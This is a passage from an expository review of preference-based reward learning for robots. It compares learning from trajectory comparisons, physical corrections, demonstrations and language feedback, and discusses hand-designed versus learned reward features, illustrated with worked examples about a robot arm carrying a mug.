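Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers for an Atari game cost about $36, for five hours of work at the US minimum wage. A day of computing cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the amount of feedback further would gain little, since computing already cost nearly as much.

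This is reasonable for a laboratory that hires contractors, but not for a household robot, whose owner would have to spend five unpaid hours answering questions. The computing estimate also assumes a simulator. The Atari runs lasted 50 million time steps at 15 per second, or more than 900 hours of play. A simulator can run that much play in a day, but a single physical robot arm would need more than five weeks of continuous movement.

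### Comparison with the robotics approaches

The table compares the 2017 method with the main early experiments on each robotics approach.

| | Deep learning from clips | Coactive learning | Active queries | Physical corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Choice between two short clips | A slightly better trajectory | Choice between two trajectories | A push on the moving arm |
| Reward model | Neural network | Weighted sum of many designed features | Weighted sum of a few designed features | Weighted sum of two or three designed features |
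| Number of answers | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per game | About five per task | 10 to 150 per task in user studies | Pushes during each trip of about 15 seconds |
| Who answers | Paid contractors, sometimes the authors | Students acting as the robot's users | Study participants | Study participants standing beside the arm |
| How the robot finds a motion | Reinforcement learning | Planner | Planner | Planner, while the arm is moving |
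| Robot | Simulated | Real | Mostly simulated | Real |
| Guarantees | None | Average regret falls as 1/√T | Greedy choice of questions is close to the best strategy | None comparable; the update is an approximation |

The gap in human time is smaller than the gap in the number of answers. At three to five seconds each, 700 comparisons take 35 to 58 minutes, while Jain and colleagues' users spent an average of 5.5 minutes per task on Baxter. But their robot started with a long list of features and a planner that could already move the arm, whereas the 2017 method had to learn the relevant features and how to move at the same time.

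A neural network could learn that the user dislikes tilting the mug without anyone designing a feature for tilt, provided its inputs showed the tilt. But a planner can use the new weights to find a better path immediately after one correction, while a policy would need more practice to make use of a new answer. On a real arm, that practice would take place with the mug near the laptop.

The paper compares its method with a different set of predecessors, including Akrour and colleagues' 2012 and 2014 systems, which used comparisons of whole trajectories on tasks with at most four degrees of freedom. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons, but because their clips were short, this took less than ten times as much human time. They also point out that Wilson and colleagues tested their method only on simulated answers drawn from its own statistical model,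 and doubt that it would extend to complex tasks or real people. The paper describes its main contribution as scale, which seems fair, since nobody had used comparisons to train deep networks on tasks this complex.

The reference list includes neither Jain nor Sadigh. Sadigh and colleagues' paper was not yet out, but Jain and colleagues' first paper was already four years old. The closest link to this robotics research is a citation of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a 2016 framework in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward. Anca Dragan co-wrote that work and also worked with Sadigh on active queries.

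### Fewer comparisons and less reliable teachers

Later researchers cut the amount of feedback considerably, although the 2017 paper had suggested that further savings would matter little. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) added demonstrations, which typically halved the human time needed to reach the same level of performance. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues explain in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) that the policy first imitates a person, and the reward network then treats the person's play as better than the program's. This brings back inverse reinforcement learning's assumption that the demonstrations are good.

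*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the amount of feedback needed without using demonstrations. Before asking for any comparisons, the robot seeks out unfamiliar situations, because an untrained policy mostly twitches and a person learns little from comparing two clips of twitching. The method also keeps all of the robot's past experience and recalculates the rewards for it whenever the reward network changes, which allows a more efficient type of reinforcement learning. With 1,400 answers from a program instead of a person, it matched learning from the true reward on simulated walking and running tasks. A modernised version of the 2017 method did not match its own true-reward equivalent, even with more answers.

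The hopping robot learned a backflip from 50 human answers, compared with 900 in 2017. The comparison is informal, since the authors were again the teachers and nobody measured how good the flips were, but an eighteenfold reduction is large enough to take seriously. A result with a simulated walker better supports the case against hand-written rewards. The walker earned the maximum score under its standard reward function while walking on one leg, and 200 human answers taught it to use both legs.

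In most of these experiments, a program that never made mistakes answered the comparisons. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with less ideal simulated teachers. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, one follows the noisily rational model, and one gives most weight to the end of each clip. Others call ties or skip questions when neither clip shows anything good. Both *PEBBLE* and the 2017 method did fairly well when the answers were correct but often did poorly when some were wrong. Ties and skipped questions did not cause this problem, and on a difficult four-legged walking task they were more useful than forcing a choice every time. This suggests that interfaces should let people decline to choose, as the 2017 one did.

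The benchmark also adds to the mixed evidence on how to choose questions. On the four-legged task, questions the reward networks were uncertain about worked better than random ones, while questions chosen only for variety did not. *PEBBLE* had found the same advantage on that task but none on two easier ones.

### From language models to direct preference training

The method's largest use has been in training language models, where people compare two pieces of text instead of two clips. By 2021, researchers had used it to fine-tune GPT-3 to summarise texts and whole books. The usual version trains a reward model on the comparisons and then improves the language model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

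Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, give a short derivation. The best policy under the penalised objective implies a reward for every answer:

implied reward = β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the old model) + a constant

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The constant is the same for two answers to the same question, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The program can therefore train the model directly to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones.

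The cancellation also creates a weakness, because only the difference between the two implied rewards matters. Suppose β is 1 and a robot's policy changes so that the implied reward falls by 1 for path A and by 4 for path B. The difference is 3, so the formula still predicts the user's choice of A with a probability of 0.95. But the robot is now less likely to follow either path, and the lost probability has gone to motions that nobody has judged. This may do little harm in a language model, but it can cause a robot arm to fail badly.

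### Back to real robots

In 2024, researchers began applying these techniques to vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into a robot's movements. These models first learn by imitating demonstrations, so they can already do something useful when preference training starts. This removes much of the trial and error that made the 2017 method impractical on a real robot arm.

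Comparisons are harder to collect for robots than for text because a robot that has knocked over a cup can't try again from the same moment, while a language model can answer the same question twice. *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) avoided the need for human comparisons. AI models divided each task into stages and wrote cost functions for them, and the program ranked the robot's attempts using these costs, task success and the policy's own confidence. In 300 trials on a real robot, average success was 50.3%, compared with 32.3% for imitation alone. However, the approach depends on the quality of the automatically written cost functions.

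Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, trained a robot on separate good and bad labels instead of pairs. An operator takes over when the robot is about to fail, and the program marks the ten actions before the intervention as undesirable. Training on 20 such trajectories raised success at fitting a square onto a stick from 65% to 85%, while imitating the same corrections left it at 65%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the gain amounts to four extra successes.

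Wu and colleagues collected real pairs, each made up of a failed attempt and its correction. When a two-armed robot makes a mistake, the operator returns it to where it was just before the error, restores the scene with the help of a saved image, and steers the robot through the correct motion. This closely resembles coactive feedback, but the operator has to demonstrate part of the task with two controllers, which is the kind of work Jain and colleagues wanted to spare the user.

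After three rounds of corrections on four tasks, including plugging in a USB connector, the robot succeeded in 92% to 99% of attempts. DAgger, a standard method that imitates the corrections, reached 80% to 88%. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) applied the same training to another robot model, also on four real-world two-armed tasks, and the training again beat a strong alternative that used the same data.

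Wu and colleagues also tested parts of their training method separately on a packing task, after one round. The figures are success rates with objects in familiar and unfamiliar positions:

| Training on the corrections | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 90% | 75% |
| Plain DPO | 13% | 5% |
| DPO with imitation | 87% | 70% |
| Full method | 94% | 91% |

With plain DPO, the implied reward of the correct motions fell far below zero, as the mug example suggests. The full method adds imitation and a penalty that keeps each implied reward close to zero. With these additions, learning from the failed attempts as well as the corrections helped only slightly in familiar positions but a lot in unfamiliar ones.

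Most of these studies train robots to succeed at a task, and everyone agrees on what counts as success. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, come closer to the original question of how someone wants a task done. Their robot arm could already put a cube on a plate after training on 100 demonstrations. In each round, the arm made a batch of attempts. The program trained one version of the policy on the preferred attempts and another on all the successful ones, then exaggerated the difference between the two. If the preferred attempts lifted the cube slightly higher than usual, the next policy would lift it higher still.

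After three rounds and 150 labelled trajectories, the maximum height of the cube had risen from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres, enough to clear an obstacle. With another 150, the time per task fell from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. Success stayed above 90% in most rounds. The preferences were simple, such as higher or faster, and in simulation the trajectories were ranked by a fixed score. A user who wants the mug kept low but well away from the laptop has to trade off height against distance, which is harder to express by picking the best of a batch.

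Rho and colleagues also tested the 2017 recipe of learning a reward and then applying reinforcement learning. Given the same number of labels, the recipe beat their method on one of three simulated tasks that required unfamiliar behaviour and lost on the other two. It did much worse than their method at raising the success rate of half-trained policies. They suggest that 50 labelled trajectories per round may be too few to learn an accurate reward. Direct methods, which skip the learned reward, avoid this problem but don't produce a separate reward function that a planner or another robot could use.

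## Whether features should be designed by hand or learned

Anyone who wants a separate reward function has to decide what it should measure. Most of the robotics researchers chose these features by hand, while Christiano and colleagues had a neural network learn them. This is the sharpest technical disagreement between the two lines of work, and researchers have since tried several approaches in between.

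### What a short list of features offers

With few features, a robot can learn from very little data. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the reward is a weighted sum of p features, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories can be enough to learn it, provided each comparison records how strong the preference is.

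The mug example has two features, so three trajectories are enough: A, with features (3, 2), B, with (1, 1), and the lower path, with (3, 1). Suppose the robot knows that the user would pick A over B 95% of the time and the lower path over A 73% of the time. Under the noisily rational model, the differences in reward are then about 3 and 1, which gives two equations:

2w₁ + w₂ = 3

−w₂ = 1

The solution is (2, −1), the user's true weights. Real users answer once and don't give percentages, and a designer rarely knows that the reward is a weighted sum. According to the paper, real datasets will therefore probably need many more comparisons.

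People can also interpret the weights on hand-designed features. An engineer who sees the weights (0, −1) knows before the arm moves that the robot will ignore the laptop, but can learn almost nothing from the thousands of weights in a neural network. A fixed list of features also makes proofs easier. For example, the proof of the regret bound for coactive learning adds up differences between vectors of known features.

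The objection to designing features by hand is that nobody can list every feature in advance. The designer of a household robot doesn't know what its owner keeps on the table, and even one complicated feature can take a lot of trial and error to define. Users may not know which features matter to them either. *Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2017) cites research showing that people often discover what they care about only while looking through the options.

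A neural network can learn a reward function directly from the positions of the arm and the objects, without a list of features. But it then has to learn both what matters and how much from the same data. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, give the example of someone who demonstrates keeping a cup away from a laptop. The demonstration would also fit a person who likes curved paths, or who only cares about keeping the cup upright. Ruling out such explanations requires many varied demonstrations.

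### How a missing feature misleads the robot

Suppose the robot has learned the user's weights, (2, −1), and is carrying the mug along path A. A cat is asleep on the table ahead. The user pushes the arm back, away from the cat, and the push happens to move the arm slightly upwards and towards the laptop. The robot infers that the user wanted a path with features (2, 2.3). With a step size of 1, the update from the 2017 work on physical corrections gives

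(2, −1) + (2, 2.3) − (3, 2) = (1, −0.7)

A second push with the same effect changes the weights to (0, −0.4). The robot now scores A at −0.8 and B at −0.4, so it will carry the coffee right next to the keyboard, even after the cat has left. The user never expressed a view about the laptop or the table. Updating one feature at a time doesn't help, because the robot would still change the weight on distance from the laptop, and two pushes would leave it with (0, −1).

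Tracking uncertainty about the weights doesn't solve this either, because the robot still assumes that some setting of them is right when it estimates which is most likely. In 2018, Bobu and colleagues proposed that the robot also check whether any of its features could explain the push.

### Checking whether a push makes sense

Their method assumes that people don't waste effort. If the user wanted the mug closer to the table, they would push it straight down. If they pushed mostly sideways and the mug happened to sink a little, they probably had something else in mind. The robot therefore calculates the smallest push that would have changed its features by the same amount, and compares it with the real one:

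β = k / (2 × (|actual push|² − |smallest push|²))

Here k is the number of directions in which the user can push, which is seven for a seven-jointed arm. β is the rationality coefficient from the noisily rational model. Most methods fix its value, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it anew for each push. A low value means the robot treats the push as almost random.

For the mug, suppose the user can push in three directions. The user pushes with a force of 4 away from the cat, which changes neither feature. The user also accidentally pushes with a force of 1 towards the laptop and 0.3 upwards. The smallest push with the same effect on the features is just the accidental part. The squared sizes of the actual push and this smaller one differ by 16, so β is 3/32, or about 0.09. If the user had meant to move the mug towards the laptop and had strayed by only half a unit, the difference would be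 0.25 and β would be 6.

The robot then needs to know which values of β are low. Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from people who had been told what to correct, and calculated β with and without the relevant feature in the robot's list. From this they estimated the probability p that a push concerns something the robot can measure. The update becomes

new weights = old weights + α × p × (features of intended − features of planned)

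When p is 1, this update is the same as the 2017 rule. If p were 0.1 for the first push away from the cat, the weights would move only to (1.9, −0.97), and the robot would keep avoiding the laptop.

In data recorded from 12 people, β was significantly higher for pushes made when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). But β varied widely across these pushes because some people pushed more accurately than others. The robot may therefore ignore a clumsy push even when it has the relevant feature.

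Twelve people took part in the main study, in which the arm carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle. In the half of the tasks where the robot had no feature for the error, the new method had significantly lower regret than the 2017 rule (p = 0.001). There was no significant difference when the feature was present. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method. They did not think that the robot understood them better or did the task better, which makes sense, since a robot that ignores a correction still makes the error.

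### Where the check fails

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the check to full demonstrations. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop, and it considered 19 combinations of weights, each with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup from a shelf, across a laptop, to the table.

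When people were avoiding the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When they were keeping the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, its confidence was low for every combination of weights, as it should have been. In another test, the person started in a different position, and some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. From those demonstrations, the robot inferred with high confidence that people cared about the laptop.

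The same thing could happen with the cat. If it is asleep on the opposite side of the arm from the laptop, the user will push the mug straight towards the laptop. No smaller push would bring the mug as close to the laptop, so β will be high and the robot will wrongly infer that the user wants the mug near the laptop.

The check can also reject good evidence. The table feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every moment, so the best path lowered the cup immediately and then moved it along just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, so the robot's model classed their demonstrations as careless, and the robot needed all twelve to identify the right weights clearly. A low β can therefore mean that the robot has the wrong model of how people behave, and the method can't distinguish this from a missing feature.

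Detecting a missing feature also becomes harder as the reward model becomes more flexible. A weighted sum of three features can explain few demonstrations, so it often fails visibly. A neural network can nearly always be fitted to a single demonstration, and Bobu and colleagues expect that ruling out every possible fit would take a lot of varied data. A short list of features is more likely to be missing something, but the robot has a better chance of detecting the gap, an advantage that is missing from the usual argument about data efficiency.

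### Flexible rewards on top of designed features

One compromise keeps the designer's features and drops the weighted sum. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, use a Gaussian process, a statistical model which assumes that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. The similarity between two trajectories is essentially

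exp(−θ × (distance between their features)²)

The number θ determines how quickly the similarity falls with distance. When θ is 1, path A has a similarity of 0.37 to the lower path and 0.007 to path B. The robot can therefore infer something about the lower path's reward from A's, but almost nothing about B's. The reward function can take nearly any smooth shape, including one that peaks at a moderate distance from the laptop, which a weighted sum of distance and height cannot represent.

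In the mini-golf study, a weighted sum would have needed extra features, such as the distance to each of the eight targets, to represent every user's preferences. In simulated driving and tossing tasks, the Gaussian process learned the reward better than a weighted sum did when the true reward was a second-degree polynomial. The weighted sum learned faster at first when the true reward was itself a weighted sum, but the Gaussian process could match it. If there are only a handful of features and the user can answer enough questions, there is little reason to insist on a weighted sum, except that its weights are easier to interpret.

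A person still has to design the method's input features. Computation becomes heavy with many features, and Bıyık and colleagues think it is often unrealistic to give the model the whole trajectory instead. If distance and height were its only inputs, a Gaussian process would learn the wrong reward from the push away from the cat, just as a weighted sum does.

*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) kept the weighted sum and added a learned feature. Its driving simulator had four hand-designed features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. A small neural network, trained on each driver's own comparisons, computed a fifth from the car's position across the road, heading, speed and distance from the other car.

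Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions for training and 75 for testing. Each training question compared the best trajectories under two plausible sets of weights. The researchers did not choose these questions by information gain, because that method could produce choices such as crashing repeatedly or reversing off the road. Adding one learned feature to the designed ones improved predictions by 2% to 21% for every driver but one, whose answers the designed features already predicted better than anyone else's. A second learned feature added little.

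The planned trajectories were almost identical for nearly all drivers when only the designed features were used, as in Sadigh's earlier study, but varied when the learned feature was added. This suggests that the drivers had looked alike partly because the designed features could not express their differences. However, the drivers never rated the new trajectories, so some of the variety may be noise from fitting a network to 70 answers per person.

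The network's inputs also limited what it could learn. It received only the distance between the cars, so it could not distinguish being ahead from being behind. Someone had to notice that this information was missing before the researchers could add an input that showed whether the cars were moving apart or closing in. With that input, the model for one driver showed a preference for being in front.

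### Letting the user teach a feature

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues let the user supply the missing feature. When the robot's existing features can't explain a push, it prompts the user for feature traces, which are short movements from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach the robot about the cat, the user would hold the arm above the cat and lead it away, then repeat this in a few other directions.

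A trace contains a lot of information because each point should have a higher feature value than every point after it. The average trace in the experiments had 31 points, which gives 465 ordered pairs. A neural network learns the feature from these pairs with the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for rewards. Training also encourages all traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low one.

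The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then returns to the push it couldn't explain. For the mug, the list might become distance from the laptop, height, and distance from the cat, with weights (2, −1, 0). If the push increased the distance from the cat by 2 units, and the robot updates only the new feature's weight, the weights become (2, −1, 2). The robot now avoids the cat, and its weights for distance from the laptop and height are still correct.

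An expert taught a real robot arm six features. Four traces were enough for simple ones, such as distance from the table or a laptop, while a feature about passing between two objects needed more. The network could not learn well from positions and orientations together because it picked up accidental correlations between them, so the researchers gave it only one kind at a time. Choosing which kind to use required some knowledge of the feature.

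The researchers then compared the method with deep inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network reward on demonstrations. They measured how close each learned reward was to the true one at 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from the training data:

| What the robot had to learn | Features taught by an expert | Features taught by new users |
|---|---|---|
| One missing feature, with two others known | Better than deep inverse reinforcement learning | Better |
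| Every feature, from nothing | Better, mainly when the reward had two or three features | No reliable difference |

The new users were 12 people with technical backgrounds, 11 of them men. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse, while the competing method learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real robot. Bobu and colleagues therefore warn against drawing strong conclusions from the second row, and hope that new users would do better with a real arm. This is plausible because several participants complained about the mouse. But errors in taught features also add up when the reward depends on all of them. So far, the evidence supports giving the robot a good list of features and letting the user add to it, but not asking the user to build the whole list.

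Users in the study were also told which feature to teach. Someone who pushes the arm because a motion feels uncomfortable may not know where discomfort is strong and where it is weak. The comparison is also incomplete, because the learned rewards it tested were trained on a few dozen demonstrations at most, and none were trained on hundreds of comparisons, as was done in 2017.

### Letting the user name a feature

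Telling the robot that the cat matters would be easier for the user than tracing a path around it. In coactive critiquing, the user improves the program's proposals, and the program asks why the new version is better only when no set of weights on the existing features is consistent with all the improvements so far. The user's answer becomes a new feature.

Suppose that on Monday the user replaced path B with path A to protect the laptop. On Tuesday the cat is asleep near path A, and the user replaces A with B. The first correction requires 2w₁ + w₂ to be positive and the second requires it to be negative, so the robot asks what has changed. This rule can catch contradictions between two efficient pushes, which the efficiency check misses. But a single careless correction can also cause a contradiction, so the robot might ask a very unreliable user for a reason every time, although this did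 not happen in the experiments.

Teso and colleagues extended the regret bound for coactive learning to a growing list of features:

average regret ≤ 2L|w\*| / (α√T) + (average slack + average missing part) / α

The missing part is the share of each improvement that comes from features the program doesn't have yet. More corrections alone don't shrink it, but the user can shrink it by naming the features that matter most.

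In experiments with 20 simulated users, having the right features mattered more than having most of them. In an artificial problem with 50 features, the critiquing program started with two and typically reached a perfect recommendation after 41 rounds, by which time it had about 30 features. Ordinary coactive learning took 11 rounds with all 50 features, but never reached a perfect recommendation with a random 80% of them. On a trip-planning problem, critiquing with about 20 features eventually did as well as coactive learning with about 75.

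A simulated user can always name a precise feature, but a real one might say "because of the cat", and the program would have to turn that into something the robot can measure. Teso and colleagues assumed that some interface would do this, and suggested a simple form in which users could combine attributes.

### Features and judgements from language models

Language models can now do part of that translation. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) shows the user one trajectory and collects a remark, such as a request to stay farther from the stove. The program encodes the trajectory and the remark as lists of numbers and adds them to get an imaginary, improved trajectory. It then trains a neural reward function to score the improved trajectory above the original. This is close to coactive feedback, except that the user doesn't have to move anything.

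*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) returns to the weighted sum. The user's spoken corrections determine which features it includes, and demonstrations determine their weights. This division seems sensible because "Watch out for the cat" identifies the feature much faster than a series of pushes could, while a demonstration better shows how wide a detour the user wants.

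Other work, including that of Abi Nader and colleagues, uses language to choose among features or inputs the robot already has. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model reads an instruction and marks which parts of the robot's input are relevant, so that the reward network learns to ignore the rest. The tests simulated 242 preferences about a mug's orientation and the arm's distance from a table, a laptop, a person and the person's face. The method matched or beat a network that received the instruction as an extra input, because that network tended to pick up accidental correlations.

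AI models can also judge the robot's behaviour directly, as with the AI-written cost functions in *GRAPE*. *Robometer* (2026) uses trajectory comparisons to train general-purpose reward models for robots, drawing on earlier work in which language models wrote reward functions and vision-language models judged success. A general model could make the 2017 approach practical in a home, because the owner would not have to train it from scratch. But judging whether a robot has put a mug on a table is different from judging whether it carried the mug the way a particular person wants.

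This work narrows the disagreement considerably. The designer no longer has to think of the cat in advance, since the user can mention it when it matters, and the result can still be a short list with readable weights. Measurement is still a problem, because the robot needs a way to locate the cat, and "distance from the cat" may not be what the user meant. They might be worried about hot coffee above it or the noise of the motors. The tests in *Masked IRL* don't address this, because the simulated users cared only about five features the researchers had listed beforehand.

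### An experiment that could settle the rest

The most useful test would put ordinary people next to a real arm, with their own preferences and their own objects on the table. Earlier studies usually told participants what to want, which guaranteed that the researchers knew the relevant feature. Everyone in the new study would give the same kinds of feedback for the same number of minutes, and only the reward model would differ:

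- a fixed list of features from an expert
- the same list, with additions from the user through a language model
- a general reward model, adjusted to the user's feedback

After training, the researchers would rearrange the table and add an object nobody had mentioned. Participants would then compare the robots' motions without knowing which model produced them. The researchers would also count how often each robot confidently learned something false, as in the example with the cat and the laptop.

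If the general model performed best with the same few minutes of feedback, that would refute, for household tasks, the argument that learned rewards need too much data. If the expandable list performed best, that would suggest that most failures of designed features come from incomplete lists, which users can fix. If the fixed list did as well as the other two, that would mean the features people care about in practice are fewer and more predictable than critics of hand-made features assume.

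## Which kind of feedback teaches most for the user's effort

The user still has to give the robot feedback, no matter who supplies the features. At the speeds seen in the earlier studies, a user can give about five corrections or at least sixty comparisons in five minutes. One correction may teach the robot more than many comparisons, so these counts don't show which is the better use of the user's time. To weigh the two against each other, researchers needed one model that covers every kind of feedback.

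### Feedback as a choice among options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat everything a person does to teach a robot as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has listed the options. To interpret a choice, the robot needs to know what else the person could have chosen. It also needs a rule, called the grounding, that turns each option into a trajectory or a group of trajectories. The noisily rational model then works as it does for comparisons, except that the bottom of the fraction covers every option instead of just two. An option that stands for several trajectories earns their average reward. For the mug, the options are:

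| What the user does | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Guides the arm along path A | Every path the arm could follow | The path itself |
| Answers "A or B?" | A and B | The path itself |
| Replaces the proposed path B with A | A and B | The path itself |
| Pushes the arm away from the laptop | Every push the user could have made | The planned path, bent by the push |
| Switches the robot off halfway along B | Switching it off, or doing nothing | Staying put for the rest of the trip, or finishing B |
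| Says "keep away from the laptop" | Every instruction the user might have given | All the paths that fit the instruction |
| Praises or scolds the robot | Praise and scolding | The path it took, or the path the user expected |

A robot can learn about rewards from being switched off if it considers that the user could have left it running. The switch-off then becomes an ordinary comparison between those two options. The user's alternatives also matter when the robot interprets speech. A robot could obey "keep away from the laptop" by never moving, but a user who wanted that would have told it to stop.

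The robot combines several kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate rationality coefficient for each kind. Jeon and colleagues add that the user's choice of method is also evidence. If the user switches the robot off instead of pushing it, that suggests a small correction would not have been enough.

### How much one choice can teach

Suppose the arm can follow four paths: A, B, C with features (5, 3), and the lower path with features (3, 1). The candidate sets of weights are the same four as in the earlier example of preference queries: (2, −1), (2, 0), (0, −1) and (0, −2). With a rationality coefficient of 1, a demonstration gives an average of 0.74 bits of information, while the question "A or B?" gives 0.54.

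But guiding an arm is harder than answering a question. If the user's coefficient is only 0.5 when demonstrating, the demonstration yields 0.38 bits, less than the question. A better question, "B or C?", yields 0.83 bits, more than even the careful demonstration, because those two paths are so different that the user would seldom answer wrongly. A real arm has far more than four paths, so a good demonstration can teach it much more than the one in this example.

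In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues had a program request either a demonstration or a comparison, whichever was likely to rule out more reward functions. Demonstrations were better at first, when the program had little information about the reward, and comparisons were better later. Over ten requests, using both led to lower regret than demonstrations alone and took fewer requests than comparisons alone.

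The simulated teachers never made mistakes, which favours demonstrations, and the program treated every request as requiring the same effort from the user. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, asked for a discussion of how much effort feedback takes. Jeon and colleagues reply that a program could easily include this effort, but someone would first have to measure it.

Comparisons teach the most when the user's effort is unlimited. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons between all possible trajectories leave fewer candidate reward functions than demonstrations or corrections do, because a comparison can rank any two trajectories, while a demonstration or correction only ranks trajectories that begin in the same situation. But a thousand trajectories form 499,500 pairs, so the result is little help in choosing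 feedback for a user who has only five minutes.

### One demonstration, then questions

In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), Palan, Landolfi and colleagues started from the idea that comparisons are more accurate than demonstrations but less informative. Their robot uses a demonstration to roughly estimate the reward weights, then refines the estimate with comparison questions chosen by volume removal. In tests on simulated driving, landing a spacecraft, and reaching with a robot arm, 10 comparisons after one demonstration worked as well as 30, 35 and 20 comparisons, respectively, without one. The demonstration therefore saved between 10 and 25 questions.

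Starting with three demonstrations instead of one helped on the spacecraft task and, early in learning, on the driving task, but it slowed learning on the arm. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce for an arm, and several poor ones can lead the robot to assign high probability to the wrong reward weights.

Fifteen people then taught a real Fetch robot to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. Each person used two methods: five demonstrations with a keyboard, and one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons. Participants thought the robot did the task better after the mixed method, and they would rather use that method again (p = 0.02 for both). Some of the robots trained only on demonstrations made no attempt to reach the goal because they had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block, which was closer to the arm in one of the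 tests than it had been in training.

Many participants struggled with the keyboard, yet they did not rate the mixed method as significantly easier (p = 0.30). One reason was that they waited about 45 seconds for each question, or 11 minutes in total. No group answered only comparisons, so the evidence that a demonstration saves questions comes from simulation. The results with real people show that comparisons can make up for clumsy demonstrations.

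*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) proves that starting with demonstrations teaches the robot at least as much as any other order. A demonstration gives the same information whenever the user provides it, but the robot can choose better comparison questions after seeing one. The paper's program treats demonstrations as very noisy, with a rationality coefficient of 0.02, compared with 1 for comparisons.

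The proof assumes that the user demonstrates without knowing what the robot still has to learn. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot explains which features it is unsure about and then requests demonstrations. The proof wouldn't apply to demonstrations given in response, which could teach the robot more later on.

Giving a demonstration is more work for the user than answering comparisons. *Asking Smarter Questions* measured the effort reported by two groups of 12 people. The group that guided an arm by hand, after hearing what the robot needed to learn, rated the physical demand at 31.7 on average, while the group that answered comparisons rated it at 3.8 (p = 0.002).

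### Asking why, and by how much

A robot can also learn more from each question by asking for a richer answer. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) asked users after each comparison which feature was most responsible for their preference. Their model assumes that people usually name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward. Between A and B, distance adds four points to A's lead and height takes away one, so the mug's user would probably say "distance". The program treats the two answers as separate evidence, so if the user picked B by accident but still said "distance", the robot would learn something true from the second answer.

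Ten students answered 20 questions of each type about how they wanted a simulated car to drive. The program then planned a trajectory from each set of answers in ten new situations. Participants preferred the trajectory learned with the extra question 74% of the time.

The extra question may also have improved the comparisons. In a small pilot study, Basu and colleagues estimated a rationality coefficient of 1.6 for ordinary comparisons and 5.65 for those with a feature question. For two trajectories whose rewards differ by one point, the higher coefficient would reduce mistakes from 17% to less than half a percent. Participants believed that thinking about features helped them compare, but the program had also chosen pairs that differed in only a few features, which are easier to judge.

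The study compared the methods using the same number of questions, but users gave twice as many answers with the richer method. The extra question also works only for features that people can name, and people can't name most of the features a neural network learns.

The method in *Asking Smarter Questions* tells the user which feature the robot is trying to learn about. This significantly improved learning in a study with 12 people (p < 0.001). Some participants liked the guidance, but one wasn't sure how much to favour that feature over the others, and another preferred to balance the features without help.

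Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, asked how much better one trajectory was. The user moves a slider between −1 and 1, and the model assumes that its position is proportional to the difference in reward, up to a maximum. Among the mug's four paths, the largest difference is the six points between C and B. If the user reserves the end of the slider for a difference that large, A's three-point lead over B puts the slider at 1/2, and the lower path's one-point lead over A puts it at 1/6. The first difference is three times the second, so

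2w₁ + w₂ = 3 × (−w₂)

and w₁ = −2w₂. Two perfect slider answers give the exact ratio between the weights, which no number of perfect choices between these paths could do.

In a simulated driving task with ten features, Wilde and colleagues compared the slider with a choice between "first", "second" and "about equal". After 20 questions chosen by information gain, the learned weights' average alignment with the true weights was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with the three-option choice. With random questions, the slider reached 0.75, nearly as good as the three-option choice with questions chosen by information gain.

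In two online studies with 18 and 14 participants, a Fetch robot learned how to serve a drink from ten answers of each type. The slider improved predictions of participants' later slider answers (p < 0.001), but participants did not rate the robot's final trajectory significantly higher. They also found the slider harder to use (p < 0.01) and no more expressive. If the robot only has to pick one good way to serve the drink, the simpler question is probably enough.

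### One learner for three kinds of feedback

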